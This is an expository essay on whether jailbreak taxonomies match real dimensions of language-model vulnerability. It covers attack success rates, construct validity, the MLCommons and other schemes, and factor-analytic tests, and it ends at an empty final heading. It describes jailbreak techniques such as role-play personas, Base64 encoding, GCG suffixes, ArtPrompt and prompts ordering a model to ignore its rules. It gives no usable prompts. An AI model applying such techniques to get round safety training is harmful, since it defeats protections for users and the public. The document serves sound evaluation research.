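# Do jailbreak taxonomies describe real dimensions of model vulnerability?

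## What would it mean for a jailbreak category to be real?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce output that its safety training or rules should prevent. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, but users keep finding ways to get the model to comply. They ask it to play a character without rules, write the request in a code, or argue that it serves a good cause. Current models are still vulnerable. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

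Researchers sort jailbreaks into categories such as role-play, encoding and persuasion. These categories may correspond to separate weaknesses in a model, each needing its own fix. Or they may describe how prompts look to human readers, while the model's actual weaknesses are divided quite differently. To tell which is true, we need to look carefully at what researchers measure when they test a jailbreak.

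### How an attack becomes a score

A test starts from a base request, something the model ought to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe an attack as a transformation of that request into a new prompt, for instance by adding a suffix or converting the text to another encoding. The target model responds to the new prompt, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successes. For $n$ base requests $P_i$, an attack $\tau$, a model $L$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 or 0,

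$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big).$$

The number means little unless the model would have refused the base requests without a jailbreak. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, therefore measures each model's behaviour on 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories before it tries any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that some were not harmful, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Even without a jailbreak, the 160 prompts had counted as successes between 31 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the model.

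The number of tries matters as well. Despite its name, ASR often counts the requests on which the attacker got through at least once, however many attempts that took. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1 percent and 392 tries, that comes to 98 percent. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, in which one method scored 0.89 on the best of 392 responses per request and its rival scored 0.31 on a single response. Anyone who compares role-play with encoding on such terms learns mostly about the counting. (Judges also make mistakes, and may make more of them on some kinds of attack than on others.)

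### How the prompt works and what it asks for

"Jailbreak category" can mean two different things. A technique category groups jailbreaks by how the prompt works, such as through role-play, encoding or persuasion. A harm category groups requests by what they ask for, such as cybercrime or harassment. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) calls these "attack" and "hazard" and describes them as orthogonal, because one technique can serve many harmful ends and many techniques can serve the same end.

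A jailbreak's technique can vary independently of its harm category, as a harmless example shows. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used the word "purple" as a stand-in for dangerous output, counting any response that contained it as unsafe. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) organised a contest in which 48 students attacked a language model, and one task was to make it reveal a hidden word. A model could be given both rules, never to write "purple" and never to reveal the hidden word. A tester could then attack either rule with role-play, by asking for a scene in which a character speaks the forbidden word, or with encoding, by asking for the word in a cipher. This gives four attacks, one for each combination of rule and technique, with the rule standing in for the harm category.

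Some benchmarks deliberately include this crossing. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in several languages, combines ten harm categories with six persuasion techniques and has two hand-checked examples for each pair, 120 in all. Without such a design, the effects of the two kinds of category are hard to separate. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, sorts its items once by the form of the request and once by subject. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) points out that HarmBench's 100 copyright items form a single block under both schemes. If a model does badly on that block, nobody can tell from the labels whether the form or the subject caused it.

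### The table of models and attacks

Almost every statistical argument about jailbreak categories rests on a table with models in the rows and attacks in the columns. Each cell records whether the attack worked on that model, for example with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Psychologists call this a response matrix and have long used it with people in the rows and test questions in the columns. Stewart and colleagues analysed one with 81 models and 398 HarmBench items, but in their matrix a 1 means the model behaved safely.

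A latent dimension, or factor, is an unobserved quantity that varies between models and that researchers estimate from the patterns in such a table. In a school exam, pupils who solve one algebra problem tend to solve the others, so a single scale from weak to strong summarises much of the information in their marks. A construct is the attribute that a score is supposed to measure, such as ability in algebra or resistance to role-play attacks. A statistician may find a clear dimension in the table that tracks how recently each model came out, and somebody may then mislabel it "resistance to role-play". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its intended construct. Researchers can calculate an ASR from any fifty role-play prompts, but they need further evidence to show that it measures a general resistance to role-play.

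### Three claims behind the word "real"

Someone who calls role-play a real category may mean only that people can apply the label consistently. This is a claim about reliability, and researchers test it by giving the same prompts to several annotators and comparing the labels. The usual statistic is kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

in which $a$ stands for the share of prompts that the annotators label alike and $c$ for the share they would label alike by luck. Two annotators who agree on 90 percent of prompts when chance would give 50 percent have a kappa of 0.8.

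Agreement varies a good deal with the label. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted prompts into harm categories based on malicious purpose. Kappa reached 0.60 or more for seven narrow classes such as keylogging and phishing, but only 0.37 for the broad class "malware". *IndicSafeEval* reports consistently high agreement on persuasion techniques, but its two annotators were checking whether an example preserved a technique they already knew it was supposed to have, which is easier than naming the technique from scratch. The kappa of 0.86 in *JailMeter* (2026) measures agreement among three people judging model responses, so it supports the judgments of whether jailbreaks succeeded but has no bearing on categories.

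Maple and colleagues require their taxonomy to support consistent labelling. Every prompt must fall into exactly one category, and they exclude, for now, prompts that mix techniques with no dominant one. These rules should raise agreement between annotators, partly by leaving out the hard cases. But even perfect agreement would show only that people can sort prompts consistently. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on which prompts begin with a vowel, but nobody expects models to be especially vulnerable to those prompts.

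A stronger claim is that models' successes and failures group statistically by category. The evidence for this has to come from the response matrix. If so, models that are vulnerable to one role-play attack should tend to be vulnerable to others, and the tendency should be weaker between role-play and encoding attacks. Factor analysis is the standard tool for finding such groupings.

The strongest claim is that the attacks in a category have a common cause, meaning they all exploit one weakness that other attacks do not. To support this claim, a researcher has to study the weakness directly, either by looking inside the model or by changing something and observing which attacks stop working.

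An invented table shows how much these claims can differ. It has results for six models on four attacks, and all annotators agree on which two attacks are role-play and which two are encoding.

| Model | Role-play 1 | Role-play 2 | Encoding 1 | Encoding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

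The labels are perfectly reliable but useless for predicting failures. Role-play 1 works on exactly the same models as encoding 1 (a correlation of 1), while the two role-play attacks have a correlation of −0.33. A difference in difficulty can't explain this. If both role-play attacks used one weakness and role-play 2 were just harder, every model that fell to role-play 2 would also fall to role-play 1, but models C and D fall to role-play 2 and not to role-play 1. Perhaps prompt length matters instead, with the attacks numbered 1 being long and those numbered 2 short. Reporting results by category would hide these patterns, because models A to D each have an ASR of 50 percent on role-play and 50 percent on encoding, although A and C never fall to the same attack.

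Results for different jailbreaks can also correlate without a shared flaw. Suppose some developers train their models against every prompt on the same public list of role-play jailbreaks, and others do not. The first group's models will resist the whole list and the second group's will not, so the role-play columns will correlate strongly even if each prompt exploits a different flaw.

A weakness can also be real without showing up as a dimension, which is easier to overlook. If every model has the same weakness to the same degree, their scores don't differ, and no statistical method will find a dimension in them. Near-perfect safety has the same effect. Stewart and colleagues wanted to examine four safety datasets but had to drop three because the models passed 92 to 94 percent of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue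 in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model of differences between people does not describe what goes on within any one of them. By the same reasoning, a factor that separates 81 language models need not correspond to a component inside any of them.

### What psychologists ask of a construct

Psychologists have argued about these matters for seventy years, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. The classic statement is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students'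 palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation alone doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The scores should also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale. They should not correlate with social class or career aims, since that would suggest the test picks up academic ambition.

A jailbreak category could be validated in the same way. A score for resistance to role-play should predict how well a model resists new role-play attacks by other authors, and much less about how it handles encoding attacks. A theory of encoding attacks might also predict that they fail on models too weak to decode the text. Each correct prediction strengthens the network, and repeated failures count against the construct.

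Cronbach and Meehl also discuss evidence other than correlation, such as watching how test-takers arrive at their answers, or intervening and testing again. For example, if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test was measuring something general, but if only the score rises, it was not. The equivalent for jailbreaks is to train a model on some role-play attacks and then test it on others that were not in its training data. They accept that a researcher may treat factors as a convenient "working reference frame", but say that anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on a substantial burden of proof.

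In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that this approach emphasized the wrong thing. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are then irrelevant to validity, and validation should study how the attribute produces the score. Applied to jailbreaks, this is very nearly the common-cause claim. A role-play score would be valid only if models had a weakness to role-play that varied in degree and caused the attacks to succeed.

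Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks the causal view is too demanding for language models, at least for abilities like reasoning. Research on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and Freiesleben sees no convincing sign yet of a mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning. Appealing to behaviour instead does not help the causal view, because a model's behaviour on one task does not cause its behaviour on another. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network and notes that it is more practical for models than for people, because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, while psychologists can ask only so much of the same volunteers. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, likewise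 use "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner state.

Refusal may be a better candidate for the stricter standard than reasoning is. Stewart and colleagues, who adopt the 2004 definition, argue that a tendency to decline harmful requests comes from an identifiable training process and so is at least the kind of thing that could exist. They tested whether one such attribute lay behind HarmBench scores but did not test causation. Vulnerability to role-play is a weaker candidate because developers do not train it in on purpose. It would be a gap left by safety training, and it could as easily be a dozen unrelated gaps.

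Whether the attacks in a category share an underlying weakness matters more for some uses than for others. An evaluator who wants to predict the results of many attacks from a few can use any category that predicts well, even if the attacks work for different reasons. But a developer who hopes to stop role-play attacks with a single fix is assuming that they all exploit the same weakness.

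## How were the existing taxonomies built, and what do they claim?

The influential paper *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts jailbreaks by two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model both to help and to avoid harm, and a prompt can set one aim against the other, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational question. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may understand a request written in a cipher without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

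Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, treat the two causes as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still understand poorly. They restate it in terms of regions of training data. Let $P$ be a model's pretraining text, and let $H$ and $X$ be the responses labeled helpful and harmful, respectively, in its safety-training data. Competing objectives correspond to $H \cap X$, the responses labeled both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization corresponds to $P \setminus (H \cup X)$, the pretraining text that safety training did not cover. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions of $X$ with too few examples to teach the model to refuse reliably. Their fourth group is mixed attacks, which combine at least two of the others.

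These categories describe models, so evidence could prove them wrong. They are also hard to apply, because someone has to decide which region an attack exploits and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. The line between no examples and too few is also a matter of degree. If a developer adds a dozen refusals written in some cipher to the training data, an attack using that cipher moves from mismatched generalization to lack of robustness, although the prompt has not changed. Because the category depends on the model as well as the prompt, the same attack may need different labels for different models.

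### How MLCommons built its tree

Maple and colleagues classified only what they could see in the prompt. Their February 2026 taxonomy (MLCommons version 0.7) follows a method from information-systems research that starts by choosing a "meta-characteristic", the one property that every category must relate to. Theirs is how an attacker manipulates a single prompt to make a model break its safety rules. This excludes multi-turn conversations, poisoned training data and instructions hidden in retrieved documents.

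They searched academic databases and GitHub lists for attacks that became public between 2015 and 2025, using a screening protocol modelled on PRISMA, a standard for systematic reviews. They classified reusable kinds of attack, such as a template that regularly gets past refusals, and required each source to describe the attack in enough detail to classify it. Under a separate rule, they included attacks that had drawn wide press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners.

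They then drafted a tree from the top down, starting from existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge. It has four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning, through misspellings or paraphrase, for example.
- Encoding Abuse puts the request into another representation, such as Base64, or wraps it in a rigid format.
- Overt Carriers make the manipulation explicit, as when a prompt orders the model to ignore its rules or assigns it a persona.
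- Composition & Ordering depends on how the parts of a prompt are arranged, for instance with harmless context placed before the harmful core.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), every further split has to follow a single stated rule. Within Overt Carriers, for example, the rule separates direct orders from role-play and templates. The finished tree has eight categories and seventeen leaves.

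The team then refined the tree from the bottom up. They placed each collected attack in the leaf that matched its dominant mechanism and flagged any that fitted several leaves, fitted none, or turned a leaf into a catch-all. They tried to resolve these cases by tightening definitions, and split or merged branches only when that failed. After each change they reclassified every attack. They alternated between drafting and testing until a full round required no new branch, split or merge, every leaf had a real example, and every attack had exactly one leaf. They also required the tree to be a manageable size and its distinctions to make sense to practitioners.

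None of these stopping rules depends on which models an attack defeats, although an attack generally had to work on some model before anybody wrote about it. The team would merge two leaves if they described the same manipulation of text or if people could not tell them apart, but not because attacks of both kinds defeated the same models. The tree's prevalence figures likewise measure how often a mechanism appeared in the collected evidence, which is a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

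Maple and colleagues also compared their scheme with earlier ones on six requirements they set, including prompt-only scope and one leaf per prompt. They judged that their scheme met all six and that no earlier scheme met more than three. The requirements concern how well people can apply and extend the categories, so the comparison supports using the scheme to build a benchmark but doesn't test whether the categories match real differences in model vulnerability. The team published the scheme before any full set of benchmark results because they had not yet analysed whether their automated judges were equally reliable on different kinds of attack.

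The results came in October 2026 with version 1.0, which did not revise the taxonomy. Version 1.0 used twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories, so at least four categories were represented by only one attack. For those categories, nobody can check whether attacks that share a label also tend to defeat the same models.

Maple and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean a way of altering text, and they assign prompts to families entirely by observable properties of the prompt. But they justify Perturbation as a separate family partly because it exploits brittle text processing and safety systems that miss paraphrases. They may be right, and if so, their division of prompts would also match a division in the model, but sorting prompts into the taxonomy does not test whether it does.

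### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

The claim that techniques and harms are orthogonal is true by definition, because an annotator can assign either label without knowing the other. The two labels can still be strongly dependent statistically, just as a shop can record the colour and size of its shirts separately even if all its large shirts are blue.

For jailbreaks, the statistical question that matters most is whether a technique works equally well for every harm. For technique $t$ and harm $h$ we can write

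$$\text{ASR}_{th} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_h + \gamma_{th},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, $\alpha_t$ is what the technique adds, $\beta_h$ is what the harm adds and $\gamma_{th}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. If every $\gamma_{th}$ is zero, technique and harm contribute separately to the success rate. The invented figures below show one model for which that holds and one for which it fails.

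| | Model A, harassment | Model A, cybercrime | Model B, harassment | Model B, cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Encoding | 30% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

On model A, role-play succeeds ten percentage points more often than encoding for both harms. On model B, both techniques and both harms average 25 percent, and success varies only with the combination of technique and harm. A report that gave only the average for each technique would make B look uniformly weak. The four labels have the same definitions for both models.

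Maple, Yucel and colleagues repeat that the two dimensions are orthogonal, but also say that "attack effectiveness varies by hazard". That could be because some harms are easier to elicit, which would appear in $\beta_h$, or because some techniques work better for particular harms, which would appear in $\gamma_{th}$. In the paper on version 0.7, the team had said that users of earlier benchmarks struggled to answer a closely related question, namely whether a failure on one harm carries over to others when the attack strategy is similar. They were right to treat it as open, because no definition of the categories could answer it.

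### One label or several

MLCommons allows only one leaf category per prompt because counting a prompt in two would inflate the coverage of both. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies, instead gives an attack every label that applies, on the grounds that a single dominant label hides combinations. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) The researchers used a language model to help with a preliminary sort of the papers, then assigned labels by hand and revised the categories over several rounds.

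They also keep attack techniques, model vulnerabilities and defences in separate taxonomies. This is useful because attacks that look quite different can then share a weakness. The vulnerability taxonomy has nine classes, including overreliance on user instructions, psychological manipulation and role-play. Of the twenty attacks in the team's experiments, sixteen have more than one technique label and sixteen have more than one vulnerability label.

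The two sets of labels are not fully independent. All five attacks that Hong and colleagues classify as obfuscation and encoding also have the vulnerability label for format exploitation. The same team assigned both labels from what was known about the attacks, so this match is not evidence that obfuscation exploits one weakness. Half of the twenty attacks are labeled "conditional compliance", which means that unsafe output appears only under specific conditions. That description fits almost any jailbreak. But Hong and colleagues say only that an attack "plausibly targets" the vulnerabilities listed for it, and they warn that "taxonomy labels alone do not establish causality".

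A compromise is to give each attack one label on each of several axes. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses two axes, which it also describes as orthogonal. "Search" is how an attack finds its prompt, from a single pass to repeated optimisation against the target, and "carrier" is how the prompt packages the harmful intent.

Other schemes start from a set of attacks and look for what they have in common. For the benchmark JailbreakRadar, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 17 attacks and grouped them into six categories by their features. They then tested the attacks on nine models, so here too the taxonomy came before the measurements. Giarrusso and colleagues drew on earlier classifications and on their contest to group 50 strategies into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload and obfuscation. They later used the taxonomy in an experiment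 on detecting jailbreaks. Their families mix descriptions of what a prompt does with claims about how it affects the model. An annotator can see impersonation in the text of a prompt, but "cognitive overload" refers to a supposed effect on the model.

How much information a single label loses depends on how often attacks combine techniques. The best figures come from the neighbouring field of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks with one or more of six classes. They gave 77 percent of the templates one or two classes, including the 38.3 percent that had just one. One of the classes, instruction manipulation, covers even a plain command and appears in 99.2 percent of the templates. Roughly three-quarters of the templates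 therefore have at most one other class, and a single label would lose little information about those.

The rule of one dominant mechanism would lose more information on attacks by people trying to beat a live defence than on curated test prompts. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from a competition in which people attacked a live defence. Adding up the shares of the six classes gives an average of about 3.3 classes per template, compared with 1.9 in the benchmarks.

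### Where the schemes disagree

Two well-known attacks show how much an attack's label depends on the rule of division. GCG searches for a string of characters, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model comply when added to a request. It guides the search with the model's gradients, the signals used to adjust a model during training. ArtPrompt replaces a sensitive word with a picture of the word made of text characters. In the table, Hong and colleagues assigned the labels shown for their scheme, and Damianakis and Psounis assigned those shown for GCG under theirs. The other labels come from applying each scheme's published definitions.

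| Scheme | What it divides by | GCG | ArtPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Gap in training | Lack of robustness | Mismatched generalization |
| Maple and colleagues | Manipulation of the prompt | Perturbation (adversarial triggers) | Encoding Abuse |
| Hong and colleagues, techniques | Attacker's access and method | Prefix/suffix manipulation, gradient-based optimization | Obfuscation and encoding, behavior vulnerabilities |
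| Hong and colleagues, vulnerabilities | Condition in the model | Conditional compliance | Response format manipulation, contextual ambiguity |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction of the text | Obfuscation, output coercion | Obfuscation |

The schemes mostly classify ArtPrompt in similar ways. Its label in nearly every row relates to an unusual form, and it would also fit the obfuscation family of Giarrusso and colleagues. The labels for GCG have less in common, since some describe how the attacker found the string, some how the string looks, and some what the model lacks. Damianakis and Psounis exclude the search method from their taxonomy on principle and classify the string by its surface form, while Hong and colleagues make gradient-based search its own category.

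Even within one taxonomy, an attack's placement can be debatable. Maple and colleagues describe adversarial triggers, a leaf of Perturbation, as suffixes and other fragments found by systematic search, which fits GCG well. But they also mention steering by prefixes and suffixes under encoding, and algorithmic prompt search under composition. An evaluator who put GCG in a different family would change the average ASR of two families without running any new tests.

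Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and found that no two divided the construction of attacks in the same way. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 matched at least one of Damianakis and Psounis's six classes. The other 709 were based on something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text reaches the model. Several schemes can be useful at once, since a developer filtering inputs and a researcher studying training failures need different groupings. But because the schemes vary so much, it is hard to assume that any one of them matches the model's own divisions just because its categories look natural.

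### What agreement between annotators can show

Whether a scheme meets the standard of consistent labelling that Maple and colleagues set is a matter for measurement. Damianakis and Psounis measured it for theirs. A language model assigned the labels, and the first author labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. They compared the two with a micro-averaged F1 score, which suits records with several labels:

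$$F = \frac{2m}{2m + e + o},$$

where $m$ is the number of labels on which the two sides match, $e$ is the number that only the language model gave and $o$ is the number that only the person gave. The score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 finer techniques. Two runs of the language model on 64 records agreed with each other even more closely, at 0.99 and 0.97.

These scores are high, but unlike kappa, they aren't corrected for chance agreement. On the benchmark templates, an annotator who labelled every record only "instruction manipulation" would score about 0.68, because almost every record has that class and the average record has only 1.9 classes. The human annotator was also an author of the taxonomy, so the comparison shows that a language model can apply the definitions much as an author intended. People who had no part in writing the definitions might agree less. The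 agreement between two runs shows only that the language model's labels are consistent from one run to the next.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether attacks with the same labels resemble each other as text. They converted the benchmark templates into numerical representations and grouped them without using the labels. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same set of techniques landed in the same group 98 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for templates with different sets. Across benchmarks, templates with the same set landed in the same group in only 0.3 percent of pairs, compared with 15 percent for pairs chosen at random. So the groups partly reflected each benchmark's writing style. The test also compares only the text of the templates, and a model might respond the same way to two prompts that look nothing alike.

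High agreement between annotators doesn't show which of two rival taxonomies is better either. Two teams could each have perfect agreement even if one always filed GCG under Perturbation and the other always filed it under obfuscation. A researcher needs evidence from models to choose between the taxonomies as descriptions of vulnerability. Each class in Damianakis and Psounis's scheme corresponds to a decision they suppose a model makes before it acts on an instruction, such as who the text comes from or whether there is a good reason to comply. They say they would merge two classes if models turned out to make the two decisions as one.

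## How does factor analysis test a taxonomy?

If vulnerability follows a taxonomy's categories, the success rates of attacks should correlate more strongly within categories than across them. Suppose researchers run three role-play attacks and three encoding attacks on 20 language models and record each attack's success rate on each model. The six attacks form fifteen pairs, six within a category and nine across categories.

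Factor analysis models what produces the correlations, so researchers can estimate how distinct two categories are and compare the taxonomy with other explanations.

### The common factor model

The common factor model treats each score as a mixture of a few shared quantities, the factors, and something peculiar to the attack:

$$x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ lists one language model's scores on the $p$ attacks, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the language models. The list $\eta$ contains that language model's levels on the $m$ factors, scaled the same way. The table $\Lambda$ has $p$ rows and $m$ columns of loadings, each of which measures how strongly one attack's score depends on one factor. The term $\varepsilon$ is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, including measurement error.

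The model assumes that the leftovers in $\varepsilon$ are unrelated to the factors and to each other. If we multiply $x$ by its transpose and average over language models, the cross terms therefore vanish, and the correlations between attacks should be

$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi.$$

$\Phi$ holds the correlations between factors, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal table with the variance of each leftover. If attacks $i$ and $j$ each load on a single factor, the formula for their correlation is just

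$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\varphi\,\lambda_j,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are their loadings and $\varphi$ is the correlation between their factors. When both load on the same factor, $\varphi$ is 1.

Suppose all six attacks have loadings of 0.8, the role-play attacks on one factor and the encoding attacks on another. Two role-play attacks then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 36 percent of each attack's variance is specific to that attack. If the correlations between role-play and encoding attacks are 0.32, the factor correlation $\varphi$ is 0.32/0.64 = 0.5, and a model's vulnerability to role-play only moderately predicts its vulnerability to encoding. If they are 0.60, $\varphi$ is about 0.94. The two categories then describe nearly the same vulnerability, because ranking models by either one would give almost the same order.

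### Attacks that only succeed or fail

Many benchmarks record only whether an attack worked, and correlations between such yes-or-no results can be misleading. If one attack works on 90 percent of models and another on 10 percent, their correlation can't exceed 0.11, even if the easier attack works on every model that the harder one does. An ordinary factor analysis might then put the easy attacks in one group and the hard attacks in another.

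Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by modelling the probability of success and giving each attack its own difficulty. In the multidimensional two-parameter model, the probability that attack $j$ works on language model $i$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_i) = \sigma\big(a_j^{\top}\theta_i + d_j\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The list $\theta_i$ contains the language model's vulnerability on each dimension and corresponds to $\eta$. The list $a_j$ contains the attack's discriminations, which, much like loadings, measure how sharply its success depends on each vulnerability. The number $d_j$ is higher for attacks that work more easily. With a single dimension, researchers usually write the bracket as $a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$, where the difficulty $b_j$ is the level of vulnerability at which the attack works half the time.

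A loading of 0.8 corresponds to a discrimination of about 2.3. An attack with that discrimination works 50 percent of the time on a model whose vulnerability equals $b_j$ and 91 percent on a model one standard deviation more vulnerable.

The IRT model is close to being a factor model in another notation. One can imagine that each attack has a hidden continuous score on each language model and works when that score passes a threshold. The correlations between these hidden scores are called tetrachoric correlations, and a factor analysis can use them in place of the ordinary ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used both approaches on a public leaderboard of capability benchmarks with more than 4,000 language models, and they cite a 1987 proof that the two are equivalent for pass/fail data. (The match is exact if a normal curve replaces the logistic one, which has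 almost the same shape.)

### Analysis with and without the labels

In an exploratory analysis, every attack may load on every factor, and the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the data without using the category labels. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero in advance. To test the role-play and encoding categories, for example, the researcher would set to zero the loadings of role-play attacks on the encoding factor and of encoding attacks on the role-play factor.

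These zeros represent the taxonomy in the equations and allow the data to contradict it. They also reduce the number of quantities to estimate. When Stewart and colleagues fitted three dimensions to HarmBench, the exploratory version had 2,631 free quantities, while the confirmatory version had 1,039 because each item belonged to only one dimension.

Exploratory factors have no names at first, so researchers label each one based on the items that load on it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an exploratory study of 29 language models in which the researchers named factors "Language modeling" and "Reasoning" in this way.

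Exploratory solutions are also never unique. For any invertible matrix $T$, the loadings $\Lambda T$ and the factors $T^{-1}\eta$ produce the same scores as $\Lambda$ and $\eta$, and so the same correlations. Researchers choose among the solutions by "rotation", a rule that favours simple patterns of loadings. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks with oblimin, which lets the factors correlate. The table shows the results for the six-attack example when the correlations are 0.64 within categories and 0.32 across them.

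| Solution | Loadings of each role-play attack | Loadings of each encoding attack | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.69 and 0.40 | 0.69 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Varimax | 0.77 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.77 | 0 |
| Oblimin | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 | 0.5 |

All three solutions reproduce the same fifteen correlations, so more data would not help choose between them. Someone who saw only the unrotated solution might report a general vulnerability to jailbreaks, plus a tendency for some models to be weaker against role-play than against encoding, while someone who saw only the oblimin solution might report two related weaknesses. Stewart and colleagues therefore used their exploratory models mainly to check whether one dimension was too few, and didn't try to name the dimensions. A confirmatory analysis avoids the ambiguity, but only because the researcher has already decided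 which loadings to fix at zero.

### General and specific weaknesses

Some models may simply be easier to jailbreak than others by any method. The bifactor model allows for this by giving every attack two loadings, one on a general factor and one on a factor for its own category:

$$x_j = \lambda^{(g)}_j g + \lambda^{(s)}_j s_{k(j)} + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $g$ is the language model's general vulnerability, $k(j)$ is the category of attack $j$, and $s_{k(j)}$ is the additional vulnerability to that category. The factors are uncorrelated, so attacks from different categories can correlate only through $g$.

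If the correlations across categories are 0.32, the general factor explains 32 percent of each attack's variance and the category factor explains another 32 percent. If they are 0.60, the general factor explains 60 percent and the category factor only 4 percent. I.e. a category can be real and still add almost nothing to what the general factor says about a model. (These figures assume that the general factor matters equally for both categories. With only two categories, unequal splits would fit just as well, so a real study needs more of them.)

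There are four main hypotheses about how weaknesses relate to categories, and each predicts a different pattern of correlations.

| Hypothesis | Factors | Expected correlations |
|---|---|---|
| One general weakness | A single factor for all attacks | No higher within categories than across them, for attacks with equal loadings |
| One weakness per category | A factor for each category | High within categories, lower across them, and near zero across them if the weaknesses are unrelated |
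| A general weakness plus categories | A general factor and a factor for each category | Positive everywhere, but higher within categories |
| Weaknesses that cut across categories | Factors that mix attacks from several categories | Some attacks correlate more with attacks from other categories than with their own |

The hypotheses overlap. In the six-attack example, two factors that correlate at 0.5 and a bifactor model with equal shares make identical predictions. Measuring how much the categories explain beyond a general factor is more useful than choosing one hypothesis. The cross-cutting hypothesis is the most damaging to a taxonomy. It would fit the earlier invented table of six models, in which success may have depended on prompt length.

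Bifactor models are flexible, so they can fit well even when the categories explain little. Hardy and colleagues checked for this by randomly reassigning test items to benchmarks, keeping the number of items per benchmark the same, and fitting every model again. If the shuffled categories fit as well as the real ones, the real ones contribute nothing to the fit. On the leaderboard, flexible models kept much of their good fit after shuffling. Hardy and colleagues concluded that benchmark labels only partly explain the correlations that remain once the general factor is removed. Anyone could run the same check on a jailbreak taxonomy.

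### How many factors?

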